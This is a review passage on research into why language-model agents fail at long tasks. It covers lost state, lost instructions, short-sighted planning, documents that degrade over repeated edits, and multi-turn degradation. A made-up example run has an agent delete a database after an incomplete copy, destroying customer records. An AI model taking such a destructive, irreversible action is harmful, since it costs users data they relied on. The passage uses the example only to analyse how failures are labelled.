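Chen and colleagues tested MAGE on MemoryArena, a set of long tasks whose parts depend on each other. With Qwen3.6-27B, the agent completed 33.3% of the shopping tasks when it kept its full history, but only 11.3% to 20.7% with six other memory and retrieval systems. These systems remove parts of the history, the reverse of giving the agent the correct state, but they can also retrieve misleading entries, so the missing history may not explain the whole drop. MAGE completed 39.3%, which fell to 32.7%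 without its check on summaries and 35.3% without the ability to go back. Some of its advantage therefore comes from finding and undoing mistakes rather than remembering the state.

MAGE made little difference on tasks with shorter histories. The agent solved 42.5% of the mathematics tasks with MAGE and 40.0% with the full history. It solved 65.0% of the physics tasks with either.

*FlowState* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) links each decision to the evidence behind it. In its example, a traveler has booked hotel A for \$200, and hotel B's price later drops to \$160. The agent follows the link from the booking to its cancellation terms and finds an \$80 fee. Switching to B would therefore cost \$240 in total, so the agent should keep A. Without the cancellation terms, an agent could reason correctly from the information it had and still adopt the wrong subgoal of switching to B.

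With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, FlowState raised success from 58.0% to 78.0% on the airline tasks of τ³-Bench, a newer version of the customer-service test, and from 73.7% to 81.6% on the retail tasks. On MemoryArena's shopping tasks, it raised the share of individual purchases that the agent got right from 21.1% to 42.9%. But the agent completed only 5.3% of whole shopping tasks, up from none, and 0.7% of travel plans, up from 0.4%. In a version that kept every recorded state visible, the agent got slightly more purchases right (44.7%) but completed fewer whole shopping tasks (3.3%), so seeing more of the state didn't make the whole sequence of purchases more consistent. These scores aren't comparable with those from the MAGE tests because the full-history results differ too much between the two.

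## How much of the failure in long tasks comes from lost state?

Giving an agent the true state shows how much its results improve, but not how often it loses track of the state without this help. To estimate how often this happens, researchers read records of ordinary runs and sort the mistakes by type.

### What goes wrong in recorded runs

In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) examined 2,518 runs in which agents repaired software, carried out tasks in a computer terminal or analyzed biological data. Human annotators marked the first mistake in each run that had one. The software and terminal runs also had a label for every step, which gave 6,967 mistakes in all. Gemini 3.1 Pro then sorted the mistakes into 88 predefined categories in ten families.

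The model also labeled each mistake as a root fault or a consequence of an earlier one. For example, if an agent installs the wrong version of a program and its next five commands fail because of it, the installation is the root fault and the failed commands are consequences. The last column of the table follows from the other two.

| Family | Share of all mistakes | Root faults within the family | Share of all root faults |
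|---|---|---|---|
| Action | 45.1% | 35% | 35% |
| Planning | 24.0% | 46% | 24% |
| Reasoning | 10.8% | 69% | 16% |
| Tools and environment | 6.9% | 75% | 11% |
| Perception | 1.5% | 51% | 2% |
| Memory | 1.2% | 74% | 2% |
| Four other families | 10.5% | 40% | 9% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that most failures start with errors of reasoning and planning, and that faulty actions are mostly symptoms. Reasoning and planning errors account for 46% of first mistakes, and faulty actions for 24%. But faulty actions are so common that they are still the largest family of root faults.

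The memory family's ten categories contain only 1.2% of the mistakes, but they don't cover every kind of lost state. About 12 of the 88 categories describe a wrong view of the situation, and most of them are in other families. Assuming something untrue about the environment counts as reasoning, working in the wrong folder as tools and environment, and believing a result that the output doesn't support as perception. Only a few, such as confusing two files, count as memory. Those four families together contain 20% of all mistakes and 31% of root faults. These shares aren't reliable estimates of lost state, because the families also include faulty logic and misused tools, and they exclude edits to the wrong file, which count as actions.

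Lost instructions are just as scattered across categories. Ignoring a constraint or drifting off the task counts as a planning failure, misreading the goal counts as a reasoning failure, and no longer applying an earlier constraint counts as a memory failure. The list also has a category for information that the agent has in its context but doesn't retrieve when needed. Gemini never used this category, but you can't tell from a written record what a model retrieved.

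### After the first mistake

In 69.5% of the runs with an identifiable first mistake, the agent never recovered to solve the task. In 38.5%, the agent never acknowledged the mistake in its reasoning. These figures exclude the approximately 43% of failed runs in which the failure built up gradually, with no single turning point.

Noticing a mistake didn't help agents much, though an agent that never notices one may well have a wrong view of the state. Agents in the terminal usually noticed their first mistake but solved only 19% of those tasks. Software agents overlooked theirs 76% of the time and still solved 72%, probably because failing tests pointed them to the error. Within each kind of task, the recovery rate was almost the same whether or not the agent had noticed. Some agents may have noticed only when the damage was permanent, and others may not have known how to repair it. A better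 record of the state would not help in either case.

Mistakes also clustered. After a correct step, the next step was wrong 3.0% of the time in software tasks and 5.3% in terminal tasks, but after a wrong step the rates were 40.4% and 58.1%. Self-conditioning would produce this pattern, but so would a broken environment or a hard part of the task.

### Do longer tasks fail differently?

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) deliberately varied task length in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*. Their test, HORIZON, defines length as the fewest actions that could complete a task, so an agent's unnecessary actions don't count. They lengthened tasks by inserting necessary steps or joining several tasks. Across more than 3,100 runs of GPT-5 and Claude 4 models on websites, operating systems, databases and simulated robots, success stayed fairly steady at first and then dropped sharply. The drop came after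 very few added subtasks on websites and later in operating systems and databases.

A model judge assigned the failures to seven categories. Four of them (environment, instructions, planning and the build-up of earlier errors) account for 72.5% of the failures, and the other three (memory limits, forgetting and false assumptions) for 27.5%. Wang and colleagues report that planning errors and forgetting become dominant as tasks get longer. Their main chart doesn't show how large this shift is, because it divides the failures by domain rather than by length. We should expect some increase anyway, because longer tasks contain more constraints to forget. Rahman and colleagues found that memory faults stayed rare throughout a run, although a late step in a run isn't the same as a longer task.

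The 27.5% is also a poor estimate of lost state because it leaves out two of the paper's own examples in which the agent has the state wrong. In both, a command fails and the agent carries on as if it had worked. One, where a shell command fails because the agent lacks permission, counts as an environment failure. The other, where an invalid command fails silently, counts as a build-up of earlier errors.

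Some of the included cases have little to do with state. In one, an agent shopping for a new product filters out used ones but later adds a "Renewed" item to the cart. The paper calls this forgetting, although the requirement is still in the agent's context. This failure is better described as a lost instruction than as lost state.

### How well do the judges agree?

Both studies measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 if two labelers agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. For HORIZON, two human experts labeled the same 40 failed runs and reached 0.61. The model judge reached 0.84 with one human annotator on 40 failures. So the judge can reproduce one person's labels quite well, but another expert would have labeled some of the runs differently.

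Rahman and colleagues compared how two Gemini models labeled mistakes. Agreement (kappa) was 0.66 on the family of a mistake and 0.64 on whether it was a root fault, but only 0.30 on the exact category. Because that last figure is so low, they don't draw conclusions from single categories, and adding up the 12 categories about state would not give a reliable total. Two models from the same developer may also make the same errors, in which case the labels are less reliable than even the 0.66 suggests.

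Finding the mistake is harder still for models. Rahman and colleagues asked six models to locate the first mistake in a failed run, and the best found the exact step in 26.8% of software runs and 32.3% of terminal runs. People located the mistakes for the 88-category analysis, so this weakness doesn't affect it directly. The weakness matters more when a model has to explain a whole failed run by itself, because the model may pick a later symptom instead of the cause.

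### One run that fits all four explanations

A made-up run shows how much depends on the coding rules.

| Step | What happens |
|---|---|
| 1 | A user asks the agent to copy 10,000 customer records to a new database, check the copy, delete the old database, and then correct one customer's address. |
| 2 | The agent starts the copy. The output ends with "8,000 records copied, connection lost". |
| 3 | The agent writes "Next I'll free up some space" and deletes the old database. |
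| 4–7 | The agent tries four times to correct the address. Each attempt fails because that customer's record is gone. |

Four different failures could have produced this same log. The agent may have overlooked the end of the output and assumed the copy was complete, in which case it had the state wrong. It may have noticed that 2,000 records were missing without this affecting its next step. It may have taken the missing records into account but failed to foresee that it would need the old database to recover them, which is bad planning. Or the instruction to check the copy first may have stopped influencing it. A judge could reasonably choose "misread observation", "ignored evidence", "skipped a step" or "ignored a constraint", and these labels belong to three different families.

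The rules for marking mistakes also bias the labels away from state errors. Rahman and colleagues' annotators mark only decisions that change something, so they wouldn't mark the misread output in step 2. The first mistake they could mark is the deletion, where the visible fault is a destructive action or a missing check. The state error therefore already looks like an action or planning error when the judge assigns a category.

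The four failed corrections add four more action errors, so at least 80% of the mistakes in this run are action errors, even if a single misreading caused them all. If we counted runs instead of mistakes, that one misreading would put the whole run among those with a state error. This partly explains why memory can account for 1.2% of mistakes here while Li and colleagues found a mismatch in 85% of their failed runs.

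Controlled experiments avoid some of this ambiguity by removing all but one or two of the possible causes.

### Bad plans with the right state

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that agents would fail at long tasks even if they never lost the state. Their agents answer questions by moving through a network of facts. To find out where a film's director was born, for example, an agent moves from the film to the director and then to a city. The agent can always see where it is, which moves are available and where each one leads, and the network always contains a path to the answer.

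The simplest strategy takes the move with the highest immediate score,

$$\pi(s) = \arg\max_{a} \hat{u}(s, a),$$

where $\hat{u}(s,a)$ measures how promising move $a$ looks in state $s$. Beam search keeps the eight best partial paths but still ranks them by adding up immediate scores. Lookahead simulates two steps for each possible move before choosing one. The researchers' own method, FLARE, simulates 16 continuations of up to three steps and uses their outcomes to revise its estimate of each first move. It then makes only the best first move and repeats the process from the new state.

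To measure short-sightedness, Wang and colleagues identified "traps", first moves that score well but lead away from the answer or make the path to it much longer. The accuracies in the table are averages over four models and two agent programs on ComplexWebQuestions, one of the three question sets.

| Strategy | Chose a trap first | Recovered after first error | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest immediate score | 55.6% | 5.4% | 59.8% |
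| Beam search | 71.9% | 11.4% | 63.3% |
| Lookahead | 23.6% | 22.4% | 66.5% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 29.7% | 71.8% |

The strategies performed equally well when the researchers forced each one to start with a correct move, and all of them failed when forced into a trap. The first choice therefore explains most of the differences in their performance.

The high rate of traps for the simplest strategy follows partly from the definition, since a first move counts as a trap only if it scores well. Most of these questions need only one to four moves, which is short compared with the runs that Rahman and colleagues studied. The models in the experiments (GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and two sizes of Llama 3.1) are also long out of date.

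Wang and colleagues also prove that a strategy based on immediate scores can do arbitrarily badly. If move $a$ scores higher than move $b$ but only $b$ leads to a reward, the strategy takes $a$ and gets nothing, however large the reward is. Looking one step further solves this example, but a reward can always be further away. For a search that looks $k$ steps ahead in a task of $H$ steps, there are environments where the loss is at least

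$$R_{\max} \left\lfloor \frac{H-1}{k+1} \right\rfloor,$$

where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward for one step. With 21 steps and a search three steps deep, the agent can miss five such rewards.

The proof applies to language models only on the assumption that their reasoning amounts to choosing by immediate scores, but a model can also consider later steps in its written reasoning. In ALFWorld, a simulated household, FLARE raised GPT-4o mini's success rate from 61.3% to 77.8%. But a model trained with reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4% without FLARE. The difference is less than one task out of 200, so training can apparently correct much of the short-sightedness too.

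These experiments show that agents can plan badly even when they have the correct state. Supplying the state removes most opportunities for tracking errors, so the experiments don't rule out those errors in other tasks or show how often each problem occurs when an agent has to work out the state for itself.

Looking ahead also requires state tracking, because to judge a plan, an agent has to work out the state after each imagined step, just as it does after a real one. In the network of facts, a program computes every simulated move correctly. An agent that has to imagine the results could get a state wrong and choose a bad first move because of it, which would look like a planning error in the record.

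### Documents that get worse with every edit

The Microsoft study *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) tested a task in which nearly everything has to stay the same. A model receives a document and an instruction to change it, such as splitting an organization's accounts into separate files by expense type. In a new session, it receives the result and an instruction to reverse the change, in this case by merging the files in date order. A perfect model would restore the original. After ten of these round trips, or 20 edits, a program compares the document with the original.

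The test covers 52 fields, from accounting and recipes to crystallography and music notation. On average, the 19 models lost about half of the content over 20 edits. The best three, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude 4.6 Opus and GPT 5.4, lost about a quarter. Python code was the exception, and 17 models preserved it almost perfectly. Newer models do much better. OpenAI's scores rose from 14.7% for GPT-4o to 71.5% for GPT 5.4, released 16 months later.

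About 80% of the total damage came from round trips that lost at least ten percentage points, while many others did almost none. Errors accumulated more slowly than a constant rate would imply. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% in the first round trip, and at that rate only 56% would have been left after ten, but it preserved 71.5%. Most of the damage in the weaker models was missing content, while in the strongest ones it was mostly content that was present but wrong.

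Forgetting can't explain these losses, because every session starts with the complete current document. The researchers also chose the sequence of edits, so the model didn't need a long plan. The losses most closely resemble faulty state updates. In the planning formula, whatever an action doesn't change carries over automatically, but a model that rewrites a document has to reproduce even the parts that should stay the same. Tasks that rearranged the whole document, such as splitting and merging, were harder than local edits.

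Giving the models tools to edit files and run code didn't help. GPT 5.4's score fell from 71.5% to 68.3%, although Laban and colleagues note that they used only a basic agent program. The damage also differs from the errors of an agent that has lost track of its surroundings, because the document itself is wrong. A model in a later session may read it perfectly and still work from the wrong content. Comparing the document with an earlier version could help, but a better memory of its current state wouldn't.

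### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, studied instructions rather than situations that change. They split complete requests into pieces and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece per turn. In one example, the user first asks for a 35-minute playlist, then asks for songs by Taylor Swift, then Maroon 5, and only later says that Taylor Swift should get 20 minutes and Maroon 5 the other 15.

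"LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation" reports on more than 200,000 conversations with 15 models on six kinds of task, including programming, mathematics and summaries. When a request was split across several turns, scores were on average 39% lower than when the model received it all at once. Putting the same pieces into a single prompt preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so their wording wasn't the main problem. The two reasoning models in the test did no better than the others.

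The study ran each task ten times to separate ability from consistency. It measured a model's aptitude by its 90th-percentile score and its unreliability by the gap between its 90th- and 10th-percentile scores. Splitting up the request lowered aptitude by 16% but raised unreliability by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their results varied much more from one attempt to the next.

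The models tended to answer too early, assuming missing details, and then relied too much on those first answers. In the playlist example, a model might divide the time equally after the third message and then build on that answer instead of starting again. The models also gave less weight to the middle of the conversation than to its first and last turns.

Lost instructions are the best explanation for this study's results, but only a partial one. Repeating all the earlier pieces of the instructions at every turn improved results by 15% to 20%, but they were still worse than with a complete prompt. If the models had merely lost the instructions, the reminders should have helped more. The rest of the problem resembles an outdated entry in the world state, because an early assumption continues to affect the answers after the user has supplied the real value.

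Agents often receive the whole task at the start, so the size of the loss doesn't carry over directly to them. It also depends on the model and the simulated user. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports an average loss of 33% in newer models, down from 39% in older ones, and only 10% to 20% for some models on Python tasks. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) notes that the simulated users never correct a model's wrong assumptions. It attributes the loss mainly to a mismatch between what users say and how models interpret it, and reports that rewriting the users' messages recovered much of the lost performance.

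*Found in Conversation* (2026) reports that training can largely close the gap, using only the model's own responses to complete prompts as examples of correct answers. Through this training, models also easily learned to wait to answer until they had all the information.
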